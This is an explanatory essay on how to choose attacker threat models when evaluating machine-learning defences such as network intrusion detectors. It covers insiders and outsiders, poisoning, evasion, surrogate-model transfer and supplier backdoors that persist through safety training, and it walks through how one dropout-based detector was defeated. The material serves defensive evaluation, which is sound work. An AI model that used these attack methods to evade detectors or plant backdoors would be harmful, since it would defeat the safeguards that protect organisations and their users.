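# Insider and worst-case attackers in the evaluation of machine-learning defences, and how to remove their advantages one at a time

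## Learned defences and the parts of a threat model

A learned defence is a trained model, or a training method, meant to stop or limit an attack. Malware detectors, spam filters, network intrusion detectors and the safeguards around a language model are learned defences, as are training methods that keep private records from leaking out of the finished model. Engineers make such a defence by fitting a model to examples rather than writing rules, and the fitted model can flag attacks that nobody has yet written a rule for. It also has weak points that a hand-written rule lacks, including the training examples and the numbers that training produced.

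The United States standards institute NIST (2025) notes that widely used learning algorithms have no information-theoretic security proofs, and that engineers mostly adopt protections because they appear to work. Evidence about a learned defence therefore comes largely from attacking it and counting how often the attack succeeds. That count depends on what the tester lets the attacker know and do.

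### One detector, five parts

A hypothetical company has two thousand office computers and a network intrusion detector, a program that watches traffic and raises an alert when a connection looks malicious. The company built the detector itself from five parts.

| Part | What it is | What an attacker gains by reading it | What an attacker gains by changing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Past connections, each with a label of harmless or malicious | Material for building a similar detector | Influence over what the next version treats as normal |
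| Feature extraction | Code that turns raw packets into a row of numbers per connection, such as duration and bytes sent | Knowledge of which properties of the traffic count | False numbers in the row, with no change to the traffic |
| Model weights | The numbers, fixed by training, that turn each row into a score from 0 to 1 | The score of any planned connection, worked out in private | Command over every score |
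| Alert threshold | The score above which a connection raises an alert, here 0.8 | How far a score has to fall | Silence for anything below the new threshold |
| Alert log | The record of alerts that the security staff read | Feedback on which attempts failed | Removal of the evidence |

The attacker has planted a program on one office computer and wants to copy the customer database to a server outside the company. *Modeling Realistic Adversarial Attacks against Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Apruzzese, Andreolini and colleagues, 2021) starts from much the same position, a foothold somewhere in the monitored network. The foothold lets the attacker send traffic through the detector, as any employee's computer does, but gives no access to any of the five parts.

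### Goal, knowledge, access and control

A threat model is a statement of what the attacker wants, knows, can reach and can change. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) treats it as a component of the defence, because without one a claim of security is often either impossible or trivially easy to refute. "The detector is secure" is such a claim. A tester can test a more specific claim, such as that an attacker who knows the features but not the weights, and who sees no alerts, will get the whole database out unnoticed in fewer than one attempt in twenty.

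The attacker's goal defines what counts as success. NIST sorts goals by the kind of damage. In an integrity violation, the model produces the output the attacker wants; in an availability breakdown, other users lose the service; and in a privacy compromise, information about the training data or the model leaks. Copying the database unnoticed is an integrity violation. Flooding the security staff with false alerts would attack availability, and working out whether a particular client's traffic was in the training data would attack privacy. The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the attacker reaches the stated goal, so the stated goal has to cover borderline cases, such as whether copying half the database counts.

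Knowledge covers facts about the system. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, divide it into the training data, the feature set, the learning algorithm and the trained parameters. For the company's detector, the list should also include the threshold. An intrusion detector may raise an alarm only when its confidence passes a set level, as Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) observe in *SoK*, and then the attacker only has to bring the score below that level. Apruzzese and colleagues think partial knowledge of the features is the realistic case. Network detectors all work from packets or summaries of connections, so an expert can guess many of the features, but the complete list has the same protections as the model.

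Access is what the attacker can send to the system and read from it. In the example, the attacker can easily send traffic but can't easily read the detector's verdicts, because alerts go to the administrators. Apruzzese and colleagues find three ways round this. If the company automatically blocks the connections that the detector flags, the attacker can see which ones don't get through. An attacker who gets into the log or the console can read the verdicts directly. If the company uses a commercial detector, the attacker can buy the same product and experiment on it in private, though the company's settings may differ. Each trial on the live network also adds odd traffic that another defence may detect, so a sensible attacker limits the number of trials. An experiment that allows unlimited undetected trials, each returning an exact score, therefore gives the attacker a great deal of access.

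Control is what the attacker can change. The attacker with the foothold controls the outgoing traffic and can slow the transfer down or split it into many small connections, but cannot edit the row of numbers to shorten the recorded duration. Researchers call a change to the real traffic a problem-space attack and a change to the row a feature-space attack. Apruzzese and colleagues point out that a real feature-space attack requires control over the component that extracts the row from the traffic. Many experiments nevertheless alter the row directly. The experimenter then has to check that the altered row describes traffic that could exist and would still achieve the attacker's goal.

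An assumption is one piece of knowledge, access or control that an experiment grants the attacker. An attacker can often have one of these without another that seems to go with it. For example, someone who can insert connections into the company's training data may not know which features the model uses. If the company stores raw packets and computes the features later, even an attacker who can read the data must guess some of the features. NIST likewise separates control over training examples from control over their labels.

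### How much the attacker knows, and when the attack happens

Three labels describe how much an attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows everything about the model, a black-box attacker knows nothing of its inner workings, and a grey-box attacker knows something in between, such as the algorithm and some of the features but none of the weights. These labels are convenient but imprecise. The black-box attacker described by Apruzzese and colleagues can submit inputs and see the model's decisions, while the one in Demontis and colleagues' experiments knows the features but cannot submit anything. Papernot and colleagues use "white box" even for an attacker with only some information about the model or its training data. Readers told only that a detector withstood a black-box attack cannot tell whether the attacker had any feedback, so a list of assumptions is more informative than a label.

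Attacks also differ in when they happen. In a poisoning attack, the attacker interferes with training by inserting or altering training examples, or by changing the model's parameters directly. In an evasion attack, the attacker shapes an input so that the trained model misjudges it during use. A backdoor attack usually requires action at both stages, because the attacker plants a pattern in the training data and later adds the same pattern to the input that the model is meant to misjudge.

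If the company retrains its detector every month on recent traffic, an attacker could send slightly larger transfers each night until a very large one looked ordinary. Papernot and colleagues describe a similar attack by Kloft and co-authors, in which inserted points gradually shifted the boundary of a simple anomaly detector that retrained on a sliding window of data. Apruzzese and colleagues call the strategy infeasible for an attacker who cannot read the training data, because such an attacker never learns whether the planted traffic went into it. The two accounts are compatible, because the attacks of this type that Papernot and colleagues review assume an attacker who knows the learning algorithm and the training set.

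Demontis and colleagues formulate evasion as an optimisation problem. Let *x* be the row of numbers for a malicious connection, *y* its true label and *w* the model's weights. The loss ℓ(*y*, *x*, *w*) measures how wrong the model is about *x*. The attacker looks for an altered row *x′* that makes ℓ(*y*, *x′*, *w*) as large as possible, while keeping *x′* within a distance ε of *x* and every entry within its permitted range. An attacker who knows the weights can compute the gradient, which is the direction in which a small change to the row raises the loss fastest. The attacker takes a step in that direction, moves the result back within the limits if necessary, and repeats until the loss stops rising.

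### Adaptive attacks and surrogate models

An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the particular defence it targets. Eniser, Christakis and Wüstholz (2020), in *RAID*, contrast it with an attack by a static adversary, who may know the protected model perfectly but not know that a detection mechanism guards it. They add that each defence needs its own adaptive attack. Carlini and colleagues give gradient masking as the typical case. Some defences distort the gradients, so that the step-by-step search above stalls, although the inputs that fool the model still exist. An attacker who knows about the distortion recovers usable gradients by querying the model, or searches with a different loss function. If the company added a second model to catch artificially slow connections, an adaptive attacker would look for traffic that passes both models, so a test with last year's evasion tool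 would reveal little about how well the second model works.

Attackers who lack the weights can still use the gradient method on a surrogate model that they train themselves. Against the company's detector, the attacker would collect traffic resembling the company's, label it, train a detector on it and run a white-box attack on that copy. The attacker would then send the resulting traffic through the real network. Attacks often transfer, meaning that an input made to fool one model also fools another. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020), a survey of the field, reports that this happens even between models trained on different data. It also reports that when there are many possible classes, a transferred attack rarely produces the specific wrong answer that the attacker chose. That limit does not protect the company, because its detector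 has only two possible answers.

Demontis and colleagues explain much of why attacks transfer by treating the loss as linear over small changes. Let *g* be the gradient of the real model's loss and θ the angle between *g* and the surrogate's gradient. A step of length ε along the surrogate's gradient raises the real model's loss by about ε · |*g*| · cos θ. An attacker who has the real weights can step along *g* itself and gain about ε · |*g*|. Using the surrogate therefore halves the gain when the angle is 60 degrees and removes it at 90 degrees. The size of *g* depends on the real model, so some models are easy to attack with any surrogate. Transfer also depends on how smooth the surrogate's loss is. A simpler surrogate usually has a steadier loss, which makes the attacker's search less likely to stop at a point that fools only the surrogate. The analysis matched their experiments on handwritten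 digits, Android malware and faces. It covers gradient-based attacks, and the linear approximation becomes less accurate as the changes grow.

### Where the strong attacker comes from

Security engineers assumed that attackers knew a great deal about their systems long before anyone trained a detector. *La cryptographie militaire* (Kerckhoffs, 1883) sets out six requirements for a military cipher. The second is that the system must not depend on secrecy and may fall into enemy hands without harm. Kerckhoffs meant secrecy about the tables, codebooks and machines; the key stays secret, and the correspondents must be able to change it at will. He reasoned that a system many people carry into battle is at risk in every engagement, even if all its users are honest. *Kerckhoffs’ Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023) draws the general lesson that any secret is a possible point of failure, so a designer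 should keep secrets few and easy to replace.

Carlini and colleagues apply the principle to learned defences. They ask evaluators to assume that the attacker knows exactly how the defence works, but they let the defender keep a small secret if it is easy to replace and nobody can extract it by querying the system. Randomness drawn afresh for each input qualifies, but a fixed random vector added to every output does not, because the attacker can recover it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one. The company's detector has no obvious secret that meets both conditions. Staff can change the threshold in a minute, but an attacker who sees which connections get blocked can estimate it. Replacing the weights requires retraining, and attacks made against the old weights may well transfer to the new ones.

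A century after Kerckhoffs, Dolev and Yao (1983) made a similar worst-case assumption about the attacker's control in *On the Security of Public Key Protocols*. They studied protocols in which anyone can encrypt a message for a user but only that user can decrypt it. Their attacker can obtain, block and replace any message on the network. The attacker is also a legitimate user who can start and receive conversations, as in Dolev, Even and Karp (1982). In one of Dolev and Yao's examples, Alice sends Bob her name and a secret encrypted for Bob, and Bob confirms by returning the secret encrypted for whoever the message names as its sender. The attacker intercepts Alice's message, replaces her name with his own and forwards it. Bob follows the protocol and sends back the secret encrypted for the attacker. They prove that putting the sender's name inside the encrypted text makes the protocol secure,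 but adding another layer of encryption to the repaired protocol makes it insecure again.

This attacker controls the whole network but is assumed to be unable to break the encryption, tamper with the public directory of encryption keys, or learn other users' decryption keys. An attacker with Bob's decryption key could read everything sent to Bob under any protocol, so the analysis could no longer tell a good protocol from a bad one. However, proofs in this model do not cover attacks on the cryptography itself, and at least one protocol proven secure in such a model was later broken by such an attack. Apruzzese and colleagues similarly exclude an attacker who can modify an intrusion detector directly, and who therefore does not need subtle evasion. In the company's case, "almost full control" could include the training data, the features and a copy of the weights, but not the power to set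 the scores or erase the alerts that the experiment counts.

Researchers disagree about how much of this to grant the attacker. Apruzzese and colleagues surveyed published attacks on learned intrusion detectors up to March 2021 and concluded that few assumed a realistic attacker. They worry that defenders will spend money on the wrong problems. Carlini and colleagues regard testing against an attacker who is unaware of the defence as a bare minimum, because it does not show how the defence would fare against stronger attacks. They accept that an evaluation's method depends on its purpose. A company deciding what to fix this year has a different purpose from a researcher asking whether a detection method works at all. Whoever tests the company's detector has to consider five parts that an attacker might read or change, in far more combinations than any budget will cover. Before the first experiment,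 they have to decide which attacker to test against, and whether to start with the weakest and add advantages or start with the strongest and take them away.

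## Choosing between an external attacker and an insider

Whoever tests the company's detector can choose an attacker by listing every point where someone could read or change the system, noting who can reach each point, and deciding which of those people the security claim has to cover. An external attacker reaches the system only through what it offers to the public or to ordinary users. An insider has legitimate or stolen access to something further in, such as the training data, code, weights or settings. The intruder with a program on one office computer is therefore an external attacker, even though the program runs on the company's own network, because it has no more access to the detector than any employee's computer has.

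### Listing the points of access

NIST lists six capabilities that someone attacking a predictive model might have. The table uses them as a checklist for the company's detector, and its last two rows cover parts that NIST's list doesn't.

| Capability | In the company's detector | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| Training data control | Adding or altering stored connections | Data engineers; anyone on the network, if the company retrains on live traffic |
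| Label limit | Deciding whether a stored connection counts as harmless or malicious | The contractor who labels connections |
| Model control | Altering or replacing the weights | Machine-learning engineers; the supplier of any ready-made model |
| Source code control | Altering the training or feature-extraction code | Developers; the maintainers of any software library the code uses |
| Testing data control | Shaping the traffic that the detector scores | Anyone with a program on an office computer |
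| Query access | Sending a connection and learning the verdict | Engineers with a test copy; in part, anyone who notices which connections the company blocks |
| Settings (added) | Raising the alert threshold | Security administrators |
| Log (added) | Deleting alerts | Security administrators |

The threshold and the log need their own rows because NIST concentrates on attacks that exploit the statistical nature of machine learning and leaves attacks on the surrounding platform to ordinary cybersecurity. The label entry is a restriction, because in a clean-label attack the attacker can add training examples but cannot choose their labels. The evaluator therefore has to record who chooses them.

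All six original entries concern what an attacker can do to the system. NIST classifies reading as knowledge, but an attacker who can read the code or the parameters without changing them may still mount a much stronger attack. The evaluator therefore needs a second list, naming the people who have read access. For instance, the administrator who runs the company's backups can probably copy the weights but cannot replace the live ones.

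NIST has a separate list of four attacker capabilities for generative models such as chatbots. It repeats training data control, model control and query access, and adds resource control, which is the ability to change documents or web pages that the model reads while it works. Someone who edits a public web page that a company's assistant later reads has this ability without having an account at the company. Query access to a chatbot also varies, since some services let users adjust how the model generates text or see the probability of each word, while others return only the finished answer.

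The evaluator has to investigate who can reach each point. *Adversarial machine learning in IoT from an insider point of view*, a 2022 review by Aloraini, Javed and colleagues, provides questions for doing this in the Internet of Things, meaning networks of sensors and other connected devices. It divides such a system into four layers: the sensors, the network, the processing layer where the model usually sits, and the applications that people use. For each layer, the evaluator asks whether it is inside the organisation's boundary and whether it interacts with the model. If both are true, the evaluator then asks what a malicious insider could do there and what that would achieve.

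Aloraini and colleagues leave out any layer outside the boundary, which would exclude suppliers. One of their examples shows how uncertain the boundary is. A government regulator puts sensors around factories and trains a model on the readings, and a polluting factory tampers with the sensors around it. They call the factory an insider, presumably because its data goes into training, but it doesn't work for the regulator and may know nothing about the model.

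### Kinds of insider

Security researchers call an authorised person who turns against the organisation a traitor. The lead engineer of the organisation's detector would be the most dangerous example, since that person knows the features, the weights, the threshold and which parts the security staff check. An experiment that gives the attacker full knowledge imitates this person reasonably well.

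A masquerader uses credentials stolen from an authorised user. The thief can open the same files as the owner but has to work out what they mean, and looking around leaves traces that the owner's routine work would not. Aloraini and colleagues describe a similar case in an experiment by Anthi and co-authors. The attacker had obtained the password to a smart home's central access point and altered malicious packets so that a learned intrusion detector would misjudge them. The detector's performance fell by as much as 47.2%. The password would let an attacker send and observe traffic, but it would not by itself reveal the detector's features or weights. An evaluator imitating a masquerader should grant the attacker the access that the stolen account provides, but not the owner's knowledge.

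Suppliers of code, data or ready-made models control a component before the company owns it, but they often know little about the rest of the system. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry. They found that 88.8% used open-source code to develop models and 48.1% took models from third parties and trained them further, while only about a quarter used no third-party models. Further training does not reliably remove a backdoor that a supplier has planted. NIST cites research in which backdoors in ready-made models persisted through users' later training, including training meant to make the model safer. A supplier of a library still has to get the altered version onto the company's machines, which Grosse and colleagues count as a practical obstacle.

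A software agent that holds a staff member's credentials can reach whatever those credentials open, so it belongs on the list beside the staff.

### Position, knowledge and control

*Adversarial Examples in Deep Learning* (Wei, Liu and colleagues, 2018) defines insiders and outsiders in a way that would make the choice much simpler. It equates an insider threat with a white-box attack from inside the organisation that runs the model, and an outsider threat with a black-box attack from outside it. The insider may know the model's architecture and intermediate calculations and may control some or all of the training. The outsider has only public, general knowledge of neural networks and can only submit inputs and read predictions.

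Many outsiders know more than this. When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download them, and NIST counts open weights as a source of model control as well as knowledge. In the survey by Grosse and colleagues, 7.7% of respondents said that their model was publicly accessible. With enough effort, an outsider can also learn how a closed system works. *SpacePhish* (Apruzzese, Conti and Yuan, 2022) cites earlier work by Liang and co-authors, who showed that attackers with no inside knowledge could defeat a phishing detector after reverse-engineering all of it.

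Many insiders know little about the defence. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) describe "invisible systems", such as network intrusion detectors, which only developers and administrators can inspect or configure. Ordinary employees generate the traffic that a detector examines, but they may not know whether, when or why it has reacted. An accountant at the company knows little more about the detector than a stranger does.

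The definition also combines knowledge of the system with control over it. The backup administrator can read the weights but can't change anything, and the contractor can change the labels without seeing the model. An experiment based on the insider that Wei and colleagues describe would therefore overstate what either of them can do.

The difference between an insider and an external attacker matters when a reader tries to learn about insiders from published experiments. Aloraini and colleagues assume that an insider has full or partial knowledge of the model, and they selected papers for their review by looking for white-box settings. In one of those papers, Abusnaina and co-authors report that standard attack methods fooled a malware detector 100% of the time. In another, Pierazzi and co-authors spliced pieces of harmless Android apps into malicious ones until the detector accepted them.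 Aloraini and colleagues observe that the perfect knowledge assumed there "can be an insider scenario", but the attacker could equally be an outsider with a copy of the detector. These experiments are good evidence of how much knowledge of a model helps an attacker, but much weaker evidence about employees, whose access has limits and whose colleagues might notice.

### What an insider lacks

*SpacePhish* is more useful for comparing an external attacker with an insider, because Apruzzese, Conti and Yuan define an attacker by where the change enters the system. They study detectors of phishing websites, which imitate trusted sites to steal passwords. They divide the path from input to verdict into four spaces: the website, the preprocessing, the model and the output. A typical phisher controls only the website, while an attacker inside the detector could change the features directly.

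Experiments in feature space therefore have a legitimate use. Altering a row so that it corresponds to no possible website reasonably models an attacker who has gained access to the preprocessing, though it doesn't model a phisher well. An evaluator can keep such an experiment as long as they identify the attacker correctly in the report.

Apruzzese, Conti and Yuan built 18 detectors from different datasets, algorithms and features and tested each against 12 evasion attacks. Their realistic attacks, which take a phisher few resources to carry out, caused a statistically significant degradation of 3–10%. They describe some detectors as immune to the most realistic attacks, with a p-value of 0.22, but this only means that the test found no clear effect, and a larger test might have found a small one. Even so, the damage was far below what earlier papers had led readers to expect. Apruzzese,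 Conti and Yuan attribute part of the gap to published attacks that are devastating but take many resources to launch.

An insider who acts at a later stage of the pipeline does not necessarily have every power of an attacker at an earlier stage. For example, the contractor who labels the company's connections might work from another office and have no computer on the company's network. The contractor could then mark malicious traffic as harmless but could not send any through the detector. The intruder can send traffic but cannot influence the labels. An evaluator who tests only against the contractor, on the assumption that insiders are stronger, therefore learns nothing about how the detector performs against the intruder.

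An attacker can always leave a power unused, so adding powers never lowers the highest success rate an attacker could reach. For an attacker with the powers of both the external attacker and the insider, that rate is therefore at least as high as for either one alone. A single baseline meant to cover both attackers has to grant the powers of both. The experiment itself measures only the success rate of the best attack the testers found, which may be lower than the highest rate possible.

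The combined rate can also be much higher than either rate alone. Suppose the intruder succeeds in 4% of attempts and the contractor, who cannot send any traffic, never succeeds. If one attacker controlled both the labels and the traffic, the rate might be 70%. Backdoor attacks work this way, and NIST describes them as the only attacks in the literature that require control over both the training data and the inputs during use. An evaluator who has reason to be confident that the two people will never cooperate can run separate baselines and report the higher rate. Otherwise, the combined baseline is the safer choice.

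### Which attackers turn up

Most recorded attacks on learned defences come from outsiders using simple methods. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues examined web pages that had confused a security company's phishing detector. According to NIST, the detector had marked 4,600 samples as uncertain, and the researchers identified 100 of them as adversarial. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images rather than using the gradient methods that dominate research. The identity-checking service ID.me, another of NIST's examples, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face recognition in the second half of 2020, with masks, deepfakes and pictures of other people. In a later case, a man in New Jersey allegedly used wigs to get fake driving licences past the same service, as part of a $2.5 million fraud.

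Such records cover only attempts that somebody noticed. The phishing sample contains only pages the detector was unsure about, so it would miss any attack that made the detector confidently wrong. The records suggest that crude attacks are common, but they are weak evidence that sophisticated ones are rare.

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues reviewed all 88 papers on attacks against machine learning, or defences against them, at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021. In 89% of these papers, the researchers evaluated only neural networks, and 63% of the papers concerned computer vision. Apruzzese and colleagues want threat models that describe the whole system and include costs. They concede that nobody can rule out more powerful attackers in future, which is the usual argument for worst-case tests.

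Grosse and colleagues surveyed defenders from April to July 2023, asking what their systems let third parties access. The shares below do not add up to 100%, partly because some respondents skipped questions.

| Part of the system | Open to third parties | Not accessible |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | 6.6% | 71.6% |
| Model | 7.7% | 75.5% |
| Submitting inputs | 39.5% | 48.1% |
| Seeing outputs | 49.1% | 37% |

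The most common combination, at 32.8%, let third parties submit inputs and see outputs but not access the training data or the model. Another 25.1% gave third parties no access. A third party could carry out a white-box evasion attack against 4.1% of the systems and a black-box one against 34.6%. Grosse and colleagues conclude from this that researchers are often too generous to the attacker, though all six types of attack they considered were possible against some systems in the sample.

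The survey answers on permitted queries can help evaluators set a limit for an external attacker. About 15.6% of respondents allowed fewer than 100 queries, and a similar share allowed an unlimited number. Only 4.8% allowed between 100 and 1,000, but eight of the eleven black-box evasion attacks in the comparison needed a number in that range. An evaluator would learn more from one experiment with a few dozen queries and another with no limit than from a single experiment with an intermediate limit.

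These percentages cover only access by people outside the company, a group that excludes both employees and clients. A system closed to outsiders may still be open to hundreds of staff. Respondents could also report only the routes they knew about, and Grosse and colleagues warn that the real exposure may be greater. Among respondents who said that outsiders could not reach their training data, 10% took more than three quarters of that data from public sources, where an outsider might alter it before the company collects it.

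There are few confirmed cases of insiders tampering with AI systems. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, confirmed in October 2024 that it had dismissed an intern for maliciously interfering with the training of a research project's models. It said the interference had not affected its commercial products. In May 2025 xAI announced that someone had made an unauthorised change to the instructions that its chatbot Grok follows on the social network X. The change directed Grok to give a particular response on a political topic and, according to xAI, circumvented the company's review process.

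Neither insider was trying to evade a learned detector, so the cases are not evidence of how often that happens, but they do help with the checklist. An intern had enough access to disrupt training, which suggests that seniority is a poor guide to what an insider can access. The Grok incident involved a change to standing instructions. NIST's four capabilities for generative models do not list this separately, so a chatbot's checklist also needs a row for settings.

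### What an attack costs

Attackers and defenders both weigh resources and risks against benefits, which helps to explain why a powerful insider may be a less likely attacker than a weak outsider. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues quote Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, who argues that computing an adversarial input takes a criminal few resources compared with engineering a tool that produces varied attacks with no recognisable signature. They add that a defence can also work by making the consequences of failure worse for the attacker, for example by raising the chance of being caught.

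The attacker's expected gain is *p* · *V* − *C* − (1 − *p*) · *L*, where *p* is the chance of success, *V* is what success is worth to the attacker, *C* is the cost of preparation and *L* is the loss if the attempt fails. Suppose that the company's customer database is worth $100,000 to whoever steals it.

| Attacker | *p* | *C* | *L* | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder in another country | 0.1 | $5,000 | $0 | $5,000 |
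| Engineer who turns traitor | 0.6 | $1,000 | $200,000 | −$21,000 |
| Masquerader with the engineer's account | 0.5 | $20,000 | $0 | $30,000 |

The engineer is the most likely to succeed but has the worst prospects overall, because failure could mean losing a career or going to prison. The masquerader has most of the engineer's access without those risks. If these figures were roughly right, a company that trusted its engineers would still have good reason to test against someone with an engineer's access.

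The defender can make a similar calculation. Grosse and colleagues observe that companies adopt a defence only if it costs less than the damage from an attack multiplied by the attack's likelihood. If a theft would cost the company $2 million and has a 3% chance of happening in a year, a defence that removed the whole risk would be worth up to $60,000 a year. The likelihood is usually a guess, particularly for insiders, and some attackers don't fit the formula well. An employee who wants revenge, or a government that wants one particular database, may value success for reasons that no market price reflects. Cost estimates are therefore more useful for deciding what to test first than for ruling out an attacker.

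### Insiders and outsiders working together

An insider and an outsider who cooperate can combine their powers. The Dolev–Yao attacker from the previous section was already both, since it controlled the network and was also a legitimate user of it. Against a learned defence, this cooperation can take two forms, which call for different experiments.

An insider can pass knowledge to an external attacker. For example, the backup administrator might send the intruder the detector's weights once and have no further contact. The company can cancel the administrator's account, but it cannot take the weights back, and retraining the detector may not undo the damage. An evaluator can imitate this by giving an external attacker a copy of the weights and no other inside access.

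An insider can also use their control to help the outsider. The contractor could mislabel the kind of traffic that the intruder plans to send. The contractor can do this only while they have the job, but the effects may stay in the model after they leave. An insider could also tamper with the code or machines used for training. NIST notes that someone who controls the source code can insert a backdoor, particularly when an organisation outsources its training. The outsider then needs to know only the pattern that activates the backdoor. The two may have no further contact, so monitoring for suspicious contact between staff and outsiders could easily miss them.

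A group of insiders can sometimes do things that none of its members could do alone. If the company requires two developers to approve every change to the feature-extraction code, only developers acting together have source code control. The evaluator should therefore work out what each group could do under the company's actual approval rules, and check that people can't get round those rules. At xAI, for example, a change to Grok's instructions went through despite a review process for such changes.

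The intruder and five inside roles (data engineer, contractor, machine-learning engineer, developer and library maintainer) can form 2⁶ − 1 = 63 groups, but few of these need a separate experiment. Extra powers never lower *s*, so a test against a group also covers every smaller group within it. To cover an intruder helped by at most one insider, the company needs to test only five pairs, which also cover all six people acting alone. One baseline with everybody's powers would cover all 63 groups, but the result may be far too pessimistic for any likely group.

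### Deciding what the claim covers

Once the evaluator has a list of people, what each can read or change, and some idea of who might cooperate, they must decide which of them to include in the claim. For the company's detector, the claim could be that an intruder with a program on one office computer, helped by at most one engineer, developer, contractor or supplier, will get the whole database out unnoticed in fewer than one attempt in twenty. This claim excludes security administrators, who can defeat any detector by deleting its alerts. The company has to guard against them in other ways, such as keeping a second copy of the log that they cannot edit.

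Other organisations would separate outsiders from insiders differently. A firm that sells the same detector to thousands of customers has to assume that one of them will reverse-engineer it, so its claim should cover outsiders who know the weights. If customers never retrain the product, the claim may not need to cover a dishonest labelling contractor at a customer's office. The developer of an open-weight chatbot has even less choice, because anyone who downloads the model can read and alter its weights. A claim limited to people who submit prompts would exclude many of the people the safeguards are supposed to stop.

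An evaluator who is unsure whether to include someone as an attacker can ask whether the company could recover from being wrong. The company can revoke a stolen password within minutes of discovering the theft, but it can't undo a leak of the weights. This is a good reason to assume the attacker knows the weights even when nobody outside is known to have them, and to be more selective about granting control, which the company can more often take back.

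## Setting up the worst-case baseline

After settling the claim, an evaluator has to choose which attacker to test. The intruder who faces the company's detector may have any combination of five advantages: the weights, the feature code, the threshold, the training data and some influence over the labels. That makes 2⁵ = 32 possible attackers. The worst-case baseline gives the attacker all five advantages. It is usually the right experiment to run first, because if that attacker convincingly fails, the other 31 should fail too.

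### Why the strongest attacker covers the weaker ones

Let *S* be the set of assumptions that a tester grants, and let A(*S*) be the collection of every attack that someone could carry out with them. Each attack *a* has a success rate s(*a*) against the defence. The highest rate that any attack can reach is

R(*S*) = the maximum of s(*a*) over all attacks *a* in A(*S*).

Let *T* contain every advantage in *S* and at least one more, such as a copy of the weights. An attacker can leave an advantage unused, so A(*T*) includes every attack in A(*S*), and R(*S*) ≤ R(*T*). For example, if attackers with the weights can get the database out unnoticed at most 3% of the time, the same limit holds for attackers without them.

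The strong attacker's success rate is an upper limit on the weak attacker's only if both have the same goal. If the strong attacker has to copy the whole database and the weak one only half of it, the weak one could succeed more often. Both must also face the same defence, so the company can't retrain the detector between the two experiments or switch on an extra monitor for one of them.

The extra access also must not add an unavoidable risk of detection. An attacker worried about the training server's access log can usually avoid the server and do what the weaker attacker would have done. The inequality can fail when the attacker has to risk detection to get the access at all, for example if the only way to get the weights is a large download that security staff would notice. Testers normally avoid this problem by giving the attacker the weights.

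A baseline can easily look like the worst case but leave out attackers it should cover. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) found that well over fifty papers on defending image classifiers used much the same rules. The attacker receives a randomly chosen image and may change it only slightly, even in the many tests that let the attacker know everything about the model.

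Gilmer and colleagues then tested a classifier of handwritten digits by Madry and co-authors that nobody had broken under the rule it was built for, which limited the change to any pixel to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. When they altered only the background pixels, but by any amount, the classifier's accuracy fell to zero. They also drew lines at random angles across the digits, which requires no knowledge of the model, and needed a median of six tries to cause an error. An attacker who draws lines knows less about the model than the attacker in the usual tests but has more control over the image, so neither is strictly stronger. The company's baseline should therefore let the intruder reshape the transfer in any way that still gets the database out.

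### What a failed attack proves

Let M(*T*) be the success rate of the best attack that the testers tried. Apart from sampling error, it is at most R(*T*). A high M(*T*) therefore proves that the defence is weak against this attacker, but a low M(*T*) may mean either that the defence is good or that the attack is bad. Repeating the same attack reduces the sampling error but doesn't test any other attacks. Testers usually can't calculate R(*T*) either. Gilmer and colleagues note that even for small changes to images the problem is NP-hard in general, so no known method solves it quickly for large networks.

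Testers can get closer to R(*T*) by trying more attacks. In *The Space of Adversarial Strategies*, Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues took well-known attacks apart and recombined the pieces into 576 attacks, 568 of them previously unexplored. For each amount of change to the input, they recorded the lowest model accuracy that any of the attacks produced. They call this an upper bound on attack performance, but it bounds only the attacks in the collection. The attacks' relative performance depended heavily on the data, the threat model and how the target had been trained, so a tester who relies on a few well-known attacks may well miss the best one.

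A stronger attacker can also fail because of a technical fault in the attack. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) attacked detectors of adversarial images, which are images altered to make a classifier mislabel them. One detector, by Feinman and co-authors, runs the classifier 30 times with different random parts of the network switched off, a technique called dropout, and flags the image if the answers vary too much. Carlini and Wagner knew the detector completely and used a method that had beaten a different detector 100% of the time, but the dropout detector caught 60% of their images.

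Their method searches for an altered image *x′* that makes

‖*x′* − *x*‖² + *c* · ℓ(*x′*)

as small as possible. The first term measures the distance from the original image *x*, and ℓ falls as the altered image comes closer to fooling both the classifier and the detector. The constant *c* sets the balance between them. Carlini and Wagner had included the detector's measure of variation in ℓ. That measure depends on the network's final probabilities, which can differ by several orders of magnitude, so no value of *c* worked and the search performed poorly. They then fixed the random choices in several copies of the network and searched for an image that fooled all the copies. This attack succeeded 98% of the time. Anyone who had stopped after the first attempt would have credited the detector with a strength it didn't have.

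A positive control is a test that an attack must pass if it works at all. Carlini and colleagues recommend running the attack on a similar model without the defence, or on a deliberately weakened model. Another control is to remove the limit on changes to the input. The success rate should then reach 100%, since the attacker could turn the input into a genuine example of another class. If a defence relies on randomness, the tester can fix the random choices and check that the attack succeeds. For the company, a suitable control would be a detector that uses only the duration of each connection. If an attack tool can't beat this detector by splitting the transfer into short connections, the tool isn't working, and its failure against the real detector wouldn't be evidence that the real detector is secure.

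Positive controls can expose a broken attack, but an attack that passes them may still be too weak. The method that failed against dropout had already defeated another detector, which was in effect a positive control. Testers therefore need to find out why an attack failed. Carlini and colleagues suggest doubling the number of search steps, which should not raise the success rate if the search has already finished. They also suggest trying large numbers of random changes. If these find successful inputs that the main attack missed, the main attack needs more work.

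If the baseline attack succeeds, someone with all five advantages can defeat the detector, but an attacker with fewer might fail every time. The tester can then use the remaining experiments to find out which advantages mattered. The successful baseline also serves as a positive control for those experiments, because it shows that the tools, the data and the scoring work.

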